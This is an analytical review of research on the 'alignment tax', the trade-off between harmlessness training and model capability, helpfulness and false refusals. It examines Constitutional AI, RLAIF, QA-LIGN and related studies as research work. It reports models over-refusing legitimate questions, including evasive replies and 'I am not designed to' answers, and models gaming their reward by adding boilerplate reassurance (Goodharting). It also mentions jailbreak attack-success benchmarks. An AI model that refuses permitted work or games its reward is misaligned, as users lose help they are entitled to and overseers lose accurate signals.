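People who see the loss of performance as an engineering problem usually start from OpenAI's fix for InstructGPT. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI added a second term to the objective that rewarded the model for predicting ordinary pretraining text. The model therefore kept training on its old skills while it learned to produce responses that raters preferred. This takes extra computing power, and developers have to choose how much pretraining text to mix in.

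Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, looked for something better. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. As its reward rose, its translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while its common-sense scores rose at first and then fell. The best remedy they found was almost absurdly simple. They averaged the model's parameters from before this training, $\theta_0$, with those from after it, $\theta$:

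$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the old model, and 1 gives the new one. Across the values in between, averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly every other method Lin and colleagues tried, including stopping early and penalising drift. It also beat rehearsal on two of three benchmarks, even when the rehearsal text was four times the size of the preference data. They suspect that any practical sample of rehearsal text is too small, since theirs covered only about 0.01% of the pretraining text.

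Lin and colleagues then averaged different layers in different proportions. On Zephyr-7B-β, a model that other developers had trained with DPO, this raised the win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3% and the reading comprehension score from 37.5 to 38.9. Since both improved, at least some of the original loss was unnecessary. Lin and colleagues say they did not eliminate the loss, and because they trained for helpfulness and harmlessness together in their main experiments, they can't tell how much of it came from harmlessness training.

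The choice of reward can also affect performance. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, used one reward for open-ended questions and another for questions with a fixed answer. They report that this improved preference scores while limiting losses on other language tasks, though they studied only helpfulness.

More recent methods try to keep harmlessness training away from the parts of the network that other skills use. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, first run general text, mathematics and code through the model and record what enters each layer. Call those inputs $K$ and the layer's parameters $W$, so that the layer computes $WK$. If training changes the parameters by some $\Delta$ for which $\Delta K = 0$, then

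$$(W + \Delta)K = WK$$

and the layer treats the recorded material exactly as before. The method strips each training update of whatever would break this condition, or nearly so, because in practice few directions are exactly free. The drift penalty in ordinary RLHF discourages every change in the model's answers, whereas this method blocks only changes that would affect the recorded material.

On Qwen2.5-7B, the attack success rate on one benchmark fell from 13.8% to 0.5%, while accuracy on school mathematics stayed at about 82%. Niu and colleagues report that most capability losses were within 1% and the worst was 2.67%, although their results include a 2.9-point drop in Llama 3's win rate on AlpacaEval. When they recorded more general material, the model kept more capability but became less harmless. The method improved the trade-off but did not eliminate it. None of their 14 benchmarks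 tests for false refusals.

In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a few hundred examples to compute one gradient for helpfulness and another for truthfulness. A gradient is the direction in which training moves the model's parameters. They then remove the part of each harmlessness update that lies along these gradients. In one comparison, mixing 10,000 general examples into the training data instead protected factual accuracy but eliminated most of the harmlessness gain.

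On Qwen2.5-7B, the average gain over the original model rose from 34% with ordinary training to 43% with their method. This headline result needs some care because it averages *relative* changes over ten benchmarks, and most of the improvement comes from a single test of factual questions, where accuracy went from 0.5% to 3.0%. The instruction-following scores are better evidence. Ordinary training cut Qwen's score from 64% to 52%, while the new method kept it at 64%. On Llama 3.1, the score fell from 67% to 43% with ordinary training and still fell to 58% with the new method.

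### The geometry of the alignment tax

Young's 2026 paper is an attempt to put all of this into one theory. It contains no experiments. It starts from the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that a network stores a concept as a direction in the long list of numbers that each layer computes. Harmlessness is then a direction $v$, and a capability such as arithmetic is another direction $c$, the one in which small changes improve arithmetic fastest. Both have length 1. Training shifts the model's representations by $\delta$, and the changes in harmlessness and capability are

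$$\Delta_S = v \cdot \delta, \qquad \Delta_C = c \cdot \delta$$

The drift penalty limits the length of the shift to a budget $B$. Young treats $\delta$ as an average over many inputs, at one layer, for a small change to the model.

Everything then depends on the angle $\alpha$ between the two directions (a different $\alpha$ from the one in model averaging). For any chosen change in capability, the greatest possible gain in harmlessness is

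$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C \cos\alpha + \sin\alpha \sqrt{B^2 - \Delta_C^2}$$

The predicted frontier is part of an ellipse. If the directions are at right angles, $\cos\alpha$ is zero and a model can become more harmless without changing the capability.

Suppose the budget is 1 and the directions conflict mildly, with a cosine of −0.3. A full step in the harmlessness direction $v$ gains 1 unit of harmlessness and loses 0.3 units of capability. Removing the part of the step that runs against the capability direction $c$ avoids the loss and leaves $v + 0.3c$. This step is slightly shorter, so it can be stretched back to full length within the budget.

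| Step | Harmlessness gain | Capability change |
|---|---|---|
| Straight towards harmlessness | 1.00 | −0.30 |
| Conflicting part removed | 0.91 | 0 |
| Conflicting part removed, then stretched to length 1 | 0.95 | 0 |

About 95% of the harmlessness gain therefore comes with no loss of capability, and the last 5% accounts for the entire 0.3-unit loss. If models really work like this, a developer who pushes for the maximum harmlessness score is making a bad tradeoff.

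The share of the gain available without losing capability can shrink when there are many capabilities to protect. Young defines the *alignment tax rate* $\tau$ as the squared length of the part of $v$ that lies within the space of all the capability directions, and this free share is $\sqrt{1-\tau}$. With one capability at a cosine of −0.3, $\tau$ is 0.09. With ten capabilities, each at −0.3 and at right angles to one another, $\tau$ is 0.9 and the free share falls to 32%. That may be why Niu and colleagues lost harmlessness when they protected more.

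Squaring also removes the sign of the cosine. A cosine of +0.3 gives the same tax rate as −0.3, but with +0.3 a step towards harmlessness would improve the capability. Young describes a tax rate of 1 as the case where any gain in harmlessness requires a loss of capability, but that holds only if the directions are opposed. If they coincide, the frontier formula gives $\Delta_S = \Delta_C$, so both rise together.

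The theory also predicts that part of the tax shrinks as models grow. A network has to fit more concepts than it has dimensions, so unrelated concepts overlap a little by accident. With 100 unrelated capabilities, this overlap adds about 0.1 to the tax rate in a network with 1,000 dimensions and 0.01 in one with 10,000. Overlap that comes from the tasks themselves, as with persuasion and manipulation, would remain at any size. Young suggests measuring the tax for each task across a family of models of different sizes to see which kind of overlap causes it.

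Young argues that earlier results fit this theory. Model averaging, for example, follows a straight line inside the curved frontier, so it should be good but not optimal. Young concedes that many other theories would fit the same results.

Harmlessness may not have a distinct direction at all. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such a direction in five open models. They took the main directions in which safety training had changed each model's parameters, then trained the models further on mathematics or on harmful answers. Changes along those directions were unusually effective both at improving mathematics and at making the models harmful. In another test, the researchers trained on a mixture of the two and removed the same directions from the update. Mathematics suffered more than when they removed random directions, while harmfulness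 fell at about the same rate.

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety is deeply entangled with general learning. They studied how later training affects a safe model, not how much harmlessness training reduces performance, and Young's theory allows for overlap between safety and general learning. But if the overlap is as large as they think, the share of the gain that comes without any loss of performance could be much smaller than 95%.

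### What a first-order argument omits

The worked example is a first-order argument, which treats the effect of a change as proportional to its size. A fuller approximation of a capability score $f$ has another term:

$$f(\delta) \approx f(0) + g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

Here $g$ is the slope of the score and $H$ describes its curvature. Removing the conflicting part of a step makes $g \cdot \delta$ zero but leaves the curvature term, which quadruples when the step doubles in length.

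Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, found this pattern in a related setting. They changed models' behaviour without training, by adding a vector to the models' internal activity as they ran. At moderate strengths, the desired behaviour increased in proportion to the vector's strength, while the chance of a correct answer fell in proportion to the square of that strength. If a weak vector adds 10 points of harmlessness and lowers accuracy by 1 point, one three times as strong would add 30 points and lower accuracy by 9. The accuracy lost per point of harmlessness is therefore close to zero for very small changes and grows as the changes get larger.

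The protected directions also change during training. When Sun and colleagues computed them only once, Qwen's factual accuracy ended at 1.5%, no better than the 1.6% it had without protection. Updating them every five steps kept it at 3.4%.

Most importantly, these methods protect only the skills that someone has chosen to measure, and these may not include answering harmless requests that sound dangerous. Young acknowledges that more than one direction may be needed to distinguish a chemistry student's homework from a request to synthesise something dangerous, and that the theory cannot show whether developers have chosen the right direction.

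### Where the views divide

One dispute is whether the comparisons were fair. Anthropic's 2022 Elo scores favoured Constitutional AI, but Bai and colleagues had told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. Anyone who blames evasion for the conflict between harmlessness and performance will think that instruction was right. A sceptic can answer that the older models had learned from workers who rewarded evasion, so they scored lower for behaving as they had been trained to. To separate the effect of the method from that of the instruction, researchers would need to compare Constitutional AI with a matched model trained from the start on feedback from human raters who discourage evasion.

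The other disputes are about where the performance loss appears. If it comes from accidental overlap, it should shrink as models grow. It may also depend on the task, since the "safety tax" experiments reported losses in reasoning that might not show up in everyday chat. The most direct test is to add to the training data safe requests that sound dangerous. If this eliminates false refusals without making the model more harmful, the original data caused them. No amount of such data would resolve the toxicologist's question, because a poisoner could send the same words and the model could not tell which of them was asking.

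## What Anthropic's 2022 comparison showed and left open

Anthropic tested Constitutional AI by having crowdworkers chat with two models at once and pick the better reply at each turn. Workers asked for ordinary assistance in the helpfulness tests and tried to provoke bad behaviour in the harmlessness tests. Bai and colleagues calculated Elo scores from 10,274 helpfulness comparisons and 8,135 harmlessness comparisons.

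The main comparison was between four assistants, each with 52 billion parameters. The helpful-only model learned from human judgements of helpfulness and had no harmlessness training. The standard RLHF model learned from human judgements of both helpfulness and harm. The other two were Constitutional AI models, which learned about helpfulness from people and about harm from an AI judge. For one of them, the judge reasoned step by step before giving its judgement. Anthropic tested 24 snapshots saved during training, including some of smaller models. All the reinforcement learning runs used the same prompts and settings.

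### The scores

DeepLearning.AI, an online education company, gives approximate scores for the large models in *Toward Safer, More Helpful Models*:

| Model | Helpfulness Elo | Harmlessness Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only RLHF | 145 | −50 |
| Standard RLHF (helpful and harmless) | 100 | 0 |
| Constitutional AI | 110 | 120 |

These scores mean that, on hostile prompts, workers would prefer the Constitutional AI model to the standard RLHF model about 67% of the time and to the helpful-only model about 73% of the time. On ordinary requests, they would prefer the Constitutional AI model to the standard RLHF model 51% of the time, but they would prefer the helpful-only model to the Constitutional AI model 55% of the time.

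Some of these gaps are too small to be reliable. If the comparisons were spread evenly, each snapshot took part in about 860 on helpfulness and 680 on harmlessness, so the gap between two models is uncertain by roughly 35 points either way, and by more if comparisons within one conversation tend to favor the same model. The 120-point lead over standard RLHF on hostile prompts is much larger than that margin, but the 10-point lead on ordinary requests is well within it, so the two models were about equally helpful. The 35-point deficit against the helpful-only model is borderline, though one would expect a deficit there.

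That deficit is the study's best estimate of the helpfulness lost to harmlessness training. DeepLearning.AI suggests that the helpful-only model scored higher because it gave more help with harmful requests, in which case the deficit would hardly count as a loss. This could explain the whole deficit only if about a tenth of the requests in the helpfulness tests were harmful and the helpful-only model won on all of them. That share seems high, since workers were supposed to be asking for ordinary assistance.

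Bai and colleagues report that having the judge reason step by step seems to make the final model slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful. This could be a small trade of helpfulness for harmlessness rather than an improvement in the method.

### From "without a great cost" to "win-win"

Bai and colleagues write that the Constitutional AI models do very well on harmlessness "without a great cost to their helpfulness". This claim covers only helpfulness, and it allows for some loss.

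Anthropic later made stronger claims. In an April 2023 policy brief, it used the same results to call Constitutional AI a "win-win situation", "both more helpful and more harmless than standard RLHF". The brief also says the method has "minimal impact on helpfulness" and, in its list of highlights, that it "improves model performance". In a 2023 post about Claude's first constitution, Anthropic repeated the win-win claim more cautiously, as something the training "can produce".

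The win-win claim compares Constitutional AI only with standard RLHF, and "more helpful" is based on a win rate of about 51%. Constitutional AI scored lower on helpfulness than the helpful-only model. Readers could also mistake the phrase "improves model performance" for a claim about skill.

Scott Alexander's widely read blog post *Constitutional AI: RLHF On Steroids* (2023) concluded that the method was more effective as well as cheaper. A footnote added that the models were also *less* helpful at a given level of harmlessness. This is true of some of the training snapshots, even if Constitutional AI has the better frontier. Bai and colleagues plotted each model at several points in its training, and set both of the Constitutional AI model's scores to zero at the start of reinforcement learning. At that point it was about as harmless as the finished standard RLHF model and roughly 100 points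 less helpful. No developer would release the half-trained version, so this result is no reason to avoid the method, but it is a reason to treat the plotted lines as records of a few training runs, which give only a rough outline of the best each method can do.

### How much of the lead was about evasion

Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. This put the standard RLHF model at a disadvantage, because it had learned from older labels that probably rewarded evasion. That disadvantage could explain the Constitutional AI model's entire lead. Suppose the two models were equally harmless in every conversation and the standard RLHF model was evasive in a third of its replies. Workers would choose the Constitutional AI model every time the standard model was evasive and half the time otherwise, which comes to 67% overall, or a gap of 120 Elo points.

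A third is a plausible figure. The paper prints replies from both models to 16 prompts, most of them about sensitive subjects, and the standard RLHF model declines to respond to seven. One of the seven is a legitimate question about the best career path for a woman. The Constitutional AI model answers it blandly, recommending any career she is passionate about. After reading such samples, Bai and colleagues describe their step-by-step model as "similarly harmless but significantly less evasive". This verdict is more cautious than the Elo scores suggest, and probably more accurate.

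The standard RLHF model's harmlessness Elo fell in the later stages of training. Bai and colleagues suspect that the model was becoming more evasive and that the workers were penalising it for this, as instructed. Its absolute harmfulness score, which has no penalty for evasion, improved over the same training.

Anthropic built that measure from conversations in which workers tried to make a single model say something harmful, then rated their own success from 0 to 4. The researchers trained a language model to predict these ratings and used it to score 256 replies to each of 64 hostile prompts. By this measure, the helpful-only model became more harmful as training went on, while the standard RLHF model and both Constitutional AI models became steadily less harmful. The researchers warn that the scores may be poorly calibrated, because different workers used the rating scale differently.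 The measure also has the opposite bias to the Elo score, since a model that refuses everything would do very well on it.

Bai and colleagues say the instruction explains why the helpful-only and standard RLHF models were much closer in harmlessness than in their April 2022 tests. They write that penalising evasion generally raises the helpful-only model's score and lowers the standard RLHF model's. They don't estimate how much the instruction contributed to Constitutional AI's lead.

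Three smaller differences also favoured Constitutional AI on harmlessness:

- **Noisy labels.** In the April project, Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of a sample of comparisons, when coin flips would give 50%. Both methods learned helpfulness from such labels, but only standard RLHF learned harmlessness from them.
- **Different workers.** The older labels came from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and Upwork, and a different company, Surge AI, supplied the workers for the new tests. The standard RLHF model had learned one group's idea of harm and then had to satisfy another's.
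- **Quantity.** The AI judge produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, while the April project had collected about 44,000 from people. The December paper gives no separate count for its standard RLHF model. If the AI judge did supply more, that is a real advantage of the method, because AI judgements are cheap, but it doesn't make each judgement better.

The AI judge was probably no better than people at recognising harm. On the 438 test comparisons Anthropic used to check its judges, the best AI judges were only approaching the accuracy of a preference model trained on human labels. This makes it more likely that Constitutional AI won because it rewarded a different kind of reply.

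The experiment is therefore good evidence that Constitutional AI made a model much less evasive without making it more harmful. Someone asking a sensitive but legitimate question would notice the difference and call it an improvement in helpfulness, although Anthropic counted it under harmlessness in its tests. There is much weaker evidence that the method prevents more harm than human feedback does.

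### Different starting points

The two RLHF models began reinforcement learning as plain pretrained models, while the Constitutional AI models had first been fine-tuned on about a million revised and helpful answers. Bai and colleagues found that this fine-tuned model was already more helpful and more harmless than a pretrained one, so Constitutional AI started ahead on both measures.

A developer choosing between the two complete training methods can ignore this difference in starting points, because the fine-tuning is part of Constitutional AI. But the difference prevents the experiment from showing that AI judgements of harm work better than human ones, since some of the improvement may have come from fine-tuning on the revised answers. Anthropic could have separated the two effects by also starting a standard RLHF run from the fine-tuned model.

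The head start may also make Constitutional AI's loss of helpfulness look smaller than it was. The Constitutional AI model's fine-tuning data included answers from a helpful-only assistant, which gave it extra training in being helpful, yet it still finished slightly behind the helpful-only model. With the same extra training, the helpful-only model might have finished further ahead. Long reinforcement learning may equally have erased the effect of the extra training, and the study included no run that could show whether it did.

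### No test of skill

Bai and colleagues report no capability benchmark for any of the assistants they trained, in the main text or the appendices. The paper's accuracy figures all measure how well a model works as a judge, whether by picking the better of two replies, telling harmful conversations from ethical ones, or naming the type of harm. The closest the paper comes to testing the finished assistants' skill is two sample prompts about computer code, which ask what a function for finding prime numbers does and what a list in a short program is for. The Constitutional AI model and the standard RLHF model both give broadly correct explanations, but two easy questions can't reveal a loss of skill.

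The helpfulness scores can't rule out a loss of accuracy either. Suppose a tenth of workers' requests have a checkable answer, and harmlessness training lowers a model's accuracy on them from 80% to 70%. The model then makes a new mistake on one request in a hundred. Even if workers catch every new mistake and always choose the other model's reply, its win rate against an otherwise equal model falls only from 50% to 49.5%. That is less than 4 Elo points, about a tenth of the uncertainty in these tests. Workers would miss many of the mistakes, since Anthropic did not expect them to do much fact-checking.

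The April 2022 results do not fully fill the gap. In that project, Bai and colleagues tested standard RLHF models on seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and language, and the larger models did better than their pretrained versions on all but one, the trivia test TriviaQA. Constitutional AI used the same reinforcement learning settings, so similar results would not be surprising. But its models, unlike the April ones, were first fine-tuned on a million answers written by another model, most of them objections to hostile requests. That stage changes the network before reinforcement learning starts, and nobody had measured its effect on mathematics or coding.

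### What happens when training goes on too long

Over-training made Constitutional AI models harsh or prone to boilerplate. In one of the December paper's examples, a user asks whether white people are superior to other races. The model firmly rejects the idea, as Anthropic wanted, but then adds boilerplate, telling the user that it's normal to wonder, that they are "valued and worthy", and that it is there to listen if they want to talk more.

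Bai and colleagues describe this as Goodharting, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Several of the principles favour replies that are friendly, respectful or thoughtful, so adding a warm sentence probably raises the reward slightly on almost any hostile prompt. The judge compares only one pair of replies at a time, so it can't detect that the model being trained gives everybody the same reassurance.

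The researchers rewrote some principles, used soft or clamped labels, and varied the principle from one judgement to the next. Varying the principle made the preference model's scores more robust than using the same one throughout. All three remedies seemed to improve the replies, but the researchers judged this mostly by reading samples, and they don't report how many replies were preachy or boilerplate before and after the changes.

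In the 2023 post, Anthropic concedes that its models had sometimes become "judgmental or annoying", and presents the added principles as an example of how easy the method is to adjust. The published samples suggest that the problem was only partly solved. Four of the step-by-step model's 16 replies include the phrase "I'm here to support you". One of these is a reply to a would-be shoplifter, and another recommends therapy in response to a question about whether Asians can be trusted. Anthropic had seen the same pattern in its early RLHF assistants.

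This behaviour appears mainly in replies to hostile or distressing prompts, so it would have little effect on a helpfulness score based on ordinary requests.

### The 2023 follow-up

A year later, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) described a better-controlled experiment on a larger model, with 175 billion parameters. The experiment tested whether a single broad principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", could replace a long list. It used nine phrasings of that principle, including one about which reply would appeal to a person who "deeply loves humanity".

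This time every model had the same starting point, a helpful assistant partway through its RLHF training. Every model also saw the same prompts for the same 500 steps of reinforcement learning. They differed in the data behind their preference models:

| Model | AI judgements | Human judgements of helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Regular Constitutional AI | 97,706, using the 2022 principles | 97,706 |
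| Good for humanity, with helpfulness data | 97,706, using the broad principle | 97,706 |
| Good for humanity, without helpfulness data | 97,706, using the broad principle | none |

The AI judgements made with the broad principle came from questions about the AI itself, such as whether it wants power or would resist being shut down, and not from harmful requests. Even so, crowdworkers found the model trained on these judgements and helpfulness data as helpful as regular Constitutional AI and nearly as harmless. The model apparently generalised from questions about an AI's ambitions to requests for help with crimes.

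The model without helpfulness data is more relevant to whether harmlessness training makes models less useful. It became less helpful as training continued. After 250 steps it was still reasonably competent, and as harmless as the model trained with regular Constitutional AI. After that it started to answer many kinds of questions with "I am not designed to". When a user asked what it would do if it were invisible for a day in a big high school, the starting model suggested pranks and stealing food from the cafeteria. By 500 steps, the model replied that it was designed for tasks like setting reminders, and offered a list of support hotlines.

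Kundu and colleagues think this happened mainly because the preference model had no helpfulness data. Their experiment supports that well, since the two good-for-humanity models were otherwise almost identical. In the version with helpfulness data, the researchers also rounded the AI judgements to plain wins and losses, to match the human ones. Half of the reinforcement learning prompts for both models were ordinary requests for help, so including such prompts was not enough to keep the model useful without a reward for answering them well. The human judgements of helpfulness were probably also a large part of what kept the model useful in the original Constitutional AI study.

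The two measures of harmlessness disagreed again, and this time they reversed the order of the models. On the absolute harmfulness score, the model without helpfulness data was the most harmless of the three and regular Constitutional AI was the least. A developer who looked only at that score would have picked the model without helpfulness data, even though it couldn't discuss being invisible. In the crowdworkers' comparisons, that model came last because the workers had again been told to penalize evasion.

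Kundu and colleagues also found that a preference model trained only on the AI's good-for-humanity judgements was better than one trained on human labels at picking the less harmful of two replies. The test used 500 pairs where four crowdworkers had agreed on the answer. So AI feedback may have had an advantage in recognising harm at 175 billion parameters that it had lacked at 52 billion.

The follow-up still doesn't show how much helpfulness, if any, a model loses through harmlessness training. Regular Constitutional AI and the good-for-humanity model with helpfulness data both became more helpful than the assistant they started from, but that assistant had completed only 250 of the 750 steps in Anthropic's full helpful-only training. The right comparison is with the same assistant after 500 more steps of helpful-only training, which Kundu and colleagues did not include in the crowdworkers'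 tests. They also left out a standard RLHF model, so the one experiment with equal starting points has no result for human judgements of harm.

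## Comparisons with standard preference learning

Constitutional AI differs from standard RLHF in three ways. A model judges which answers are harmful, written principles guide its judgements, and the assistant trains on revised answers. Anthropic's 2022 experiment changed all three at once, so it can't show which one caused the results. Developers could use cheap AI labels and skip the critiques and revisions if the AI judge was responsible, or keep their human judges and add revisions to ordinary RLHF if the revisions were.

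Later studies only partly separate the three. *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) applies the whole method to Llama 3-8B but has no preference-learning baseline. Most of the others compare two training methods but leave out revision.

### Replacing only the judge

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, tested the effect of changing only the judge, from humans to an AI. This Google study first appeared in 2023 and used models that are now very old. They took the public comparisons from Anthropic's April 2022 project and trained one reward model on the human choices and another on choices that a large model, PaLM 2 L, made between the same replies. Then they used each reward model to train the same small assistant, PaLM 2 XS, by reinforcement learning. The AI judge had no constitution. For harmlessness, the prompt that worked best consisted of little more than a question about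 which reply was better and two worked examples.

Human evaluators rated as harmless 88% of replies from the model trained on AI feedback, 76% from the RLHF model, and 64% from the instruction-tuned model that both started from. On ordinary requests, people preferred the AI-feedback model to the RLHF model 52% of the time, which is indistinguishable from a tie. Reply length doesn't explain these results, since statistically correcting for it gave harmless rates of 91% and 78%, respectively, and a win rate of 50%.

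Lee and colleagues trained separate reward models and separate assistants for the two tasks. The assistant behind the 88% figure had no training on the helpfulness comparisons, and the one behind the 52% figure had none on the harmlessness comparisons. The study therefore doesn't measure a trade-off within one model, so its results don't show whether AI feedback makes a model more harmless without making it less helpful. A model that refused every request would also get a high harmless rate, just as it would get a low attack success rate.

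The AI judge agreed with the human labels on harm only 69% to 72% of the time, depending on the prompt. The reward model trained on its choices was also slightly worse than the human-trained one at predicting which reply people had labelled less harmful, with 69.7% accuracy against 72.1%. Yet human evaluators found the assistant trained with this reward model more harmless. This may be because some of the old labels were wrong. Anthropic's own researchers had often disagreed with the crowdworkers who wrote them, so the AI judge may sometimes have been right when it disagreed with the labels.

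The judge was also much larger than the assistant, so the assistant could learn from a more capable model's judgement. Lee and colleagues tried a judge the same size as the assistant for summarisation. People still preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time, compared with 71% when the judge was large. The researchers didn't test a same-size judge for harmlessness, where small judges can fail badly.

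### When the AI judge is wrong

Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *RLCD*, rebuilt the AI-feedback stage of Constitutional AI with Meta's early LLaMA models. They used Anthropic's 16 principles for judging pairs, but left out revision and trained no model on human feedback. They then tested the resulting preference models on 2,000 of Anthropic's human-labelled comparisons. On harm, the preference model matched the human labels 35.6% of the time when the judge had 7 billion parameters and 45.7% when it had 30 billion, both below the 50% expected by chance.

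Yang and colleagues blame how AI feedback usually generates pairs of replies. Both replies come from the same prompt, so they are often about equally bad. In one example, both help the user to smear someone, and the judge still gives one a 58% chance of being better. This explains noisy labels well, but noise alone would pull agreement towards 50%, not below it. The small judge must have had some systematic preference that people didn't share. It may have favoured replies that did what the user asked, as Anthropic's preference models did when trained mainly on helpfulness data.

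Their alternative needs no judge. The model writes one reply under an instruction to be harmless and another under an instruction to be harmful, and the first is automatically labelled as preferred. When 7-billion-parameter models produced the data, people rated the assistant trained this way clearly less harmful than the one trained with AI feedback, with average scores of 5.6 and 3.4 on a scale where 4.5 each is a tie. With 30-billion-parameter models, the scores were 4.7 and 4.3. The two assistants were about equally helpful on the same hostile prompts at both model sizes.

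The most informative test kept these contrasting replies and changed only the labels. One assistant was trained on the automatic labels and another on an AI judge's choices between the same replies. GPT-4 rated the first assistant less harmful in 86% of comparisons when the judge was small, but in only 55% when a larger judge with 30 billion parameters was used. A comparison that uses a weak judge can make AI feedback look much worse than it is. A judge's agreement with people is also a poor guide to how well its feedback works, because training on the larger judge's choices reduced harm reasonably well even though that judge agreed with people less than half the time.

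A bad judge can also lower helpfulness, and the loss is easy to mistake for a cost of harmlessness. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HRLAIF*, trained a 13-billion-parameter Chinese and English assistant at Tencent on ChatGPT's judgements. Their training prompts included mathematics, general questions and toxic requests. Human evaluators found 62.9% of the assistant's answers to 240 test prompts satisfactory before this training, 58.3% after it, and 54.6% after more training. Its average score on four benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics also fell, from 47.3 to 39.4.

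Yet in direct comparisons, evaluators preferred the less satisfactory model to the original, with a win rate of 58%. It had learned to write longer, more detailed answers. The extra detail improved answers that were already right, but it also introduced mistakes. A developer who looked only at the win rate would have thought that training had made the model more useful.

Harmlessness training was probably not the cause. Li and colleagues found that ChatGPT's choices matched people's 58.6% of the time overall and only 48.1% of the time on multiple-choice questions. It rewarded detail because it often failed to identify the correct answer. They then gave it the correct answers to mathematics and multiple-choice questions, which raised its accuracy on both to at least 80%. The assistant trained with this improved method satisfied evaluators on 65% of prompts, and its benchmark average stayed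 at 47.3.

The improved method also included revision. GPT-4 looked for harmful answers, the assistant rewrote about 1,000 of them, and each rewrite became the preferred answer in a pair with its original. Human checkers found that GPT-4 was about 88% accurate at spotting harm. That is higher than the 69% to 72% at Google, but deciding whether one answer is harmful is easier than deciding which of two is worse.

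Li and colleagues came closer than the other studies to isolating the effect of revision because they left out only this step. The lowest share of toxic answers on one test was 0.31% with the rewritten pairs and 0.61% without them. The best benchmark average was 47.5 with them and 47.8 without. Li and colleagues see a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness in these numbers, but 0.3 points is too small to be strong evidence, and the figures in each pair may come from different snapshots of the model. The step also added new harmful prompts, so revision wasn't the only change. As at Meta, no model learned from human feedback.

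The content of the written principles can matter. *Statutory AI* compared articles of law with Anthropic's general principles as guides for revising answers, without any training. Cases where only the articles of law removed the harm outnumbered cases where only the general principles did, by roughly 1.5 to 4.5 times. The legal version needed one round of revision instead of four. These results don't show whether the content would matter as much after training.

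### How QA-LIGN works

Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2025), in *QA-LIGN*, combined an AI judge, written principles and revision, and compared the result with DPO. They started with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 that another developer had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. They trained this model as the assistant and also used it as the judge, because judges with safety training often refused to assess harmful material.

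Two stronger models expanded three principles, helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, into a questionnaire of 167 questions about an answer. Of these, 42 are yes-or-no gates, such as whether the answer avoids giving specific steps or tools to cause harm. The rest ask for a grade from A to F. The questions fall into 40 groups. If an answer fails any gate in a group, that group's score is −1. Otherwise it gets the lowest grade in the group, with A worth 1, B 0.5, C 0.1, D −0.5 and F −1. The average over a principle's groups gives the answer's score for that principle: $h$ for harmlessness, $u$ for helpfulness and $t$ for honesty. The overall score is

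$$R = \min\big(h,\ \tfrac{1}{3}(h + u + t)\big)$$

A harmful answer can't earn a good score by being useful, since $R$ is never higher than the harmlessness score. But a stock refusal also scores poorly. If it scores 1 for harmlessness, 0.5 for honesty and −0.6 for helpfulness, $R$ is only 0.3. A refusal that explains the problem and suggests a lawful alternative might score 1, 0.7 and 0.4, which raises $R$ to 0.7.

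The assistant first learned a format from 500 examples: write a draft, criticise it in a sentence or two, then write a revision. Reinforcement learning followed, on 1,600 other harmful prompts. For each prompt the assistant produced five complete outputs, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. The reward was the draft's score $R_1$ plus the revision's score $R_2$, with a bonus of ten times the gain if the revision was better and a penalty equal to the loss if it was worse. Collecting terms gives

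$$\text{reward} = \begin{cases} 11R_2 - 9R_1 & \text{if } R_2 > R_1 \\ 2R_2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Because the bonus for improvement is so large, a better draft never increases the reward directly and often lowers it. An output with a harmful draft scoring −0.6 and a revision scoring 0.6 earns 12 points. An output with a draft scoring 0.6 and a revision scoring 0.7 earns only 2.3, though both of its answers score at least as high as the first output's revision.

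Dineen and colleagues report that harmful drafts persisted after training. They expect longer training to fix this, but the formula gives little reason to think so. Bell and colleagues later penalised bad drafts for this reason.

### The results against DPO

The DPO baseline used the same 1,600 prompts. The preferred answer to each came from Meta's official Llama 3.1 assistant, which has safety training, and the rejected answer came from the uncensored model. The researchers ran DPO for 100 steps, the same number as QA-LIGN, and separately for 800.

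| Measure (lower is better) | Starting model | DPO, 100 steps | DPO, 800 steps | QA-LIGN, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, six standard tests | 44% | 34.9% | 18.4% | 18.7% |
| Attack success, HarmBench | 76% | 67.3% | 43.0% | 51.8% |
| False refusals, 200 safe prompts | 5% | 4.8% | 6.5% | 0.67% |

The starting model's figures are averages across the separate tests. After the same number of training steps, QA-LIGN was much less harmful than DPO. The longer DPO run about tied with QA-LIGN on the standard tests and beat it on HarmBench, which includes prompts that attackers have disguised or optimised to get past a model's refusals. The longer DPO run did better on six of HarmBench's seven sets of attacks. On the seventh, AutoDAN, attacks succeeded 53% of the time against QA-LIGN and 80% against the longer DPO run.

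The tie depends on how the test results are averaged. One test, ALERT, supplies 91% of the prompts in the standard tests, and the two methods score almost the same on it. If all six tests count equally, attack success is about 26% for QA-LIGN, 35% for the longer DPO run and 61% for the shorter one. QA-LIGN's reported average of 18.7% is also uncertain, because its results on the separate tests combine to 16.6%.

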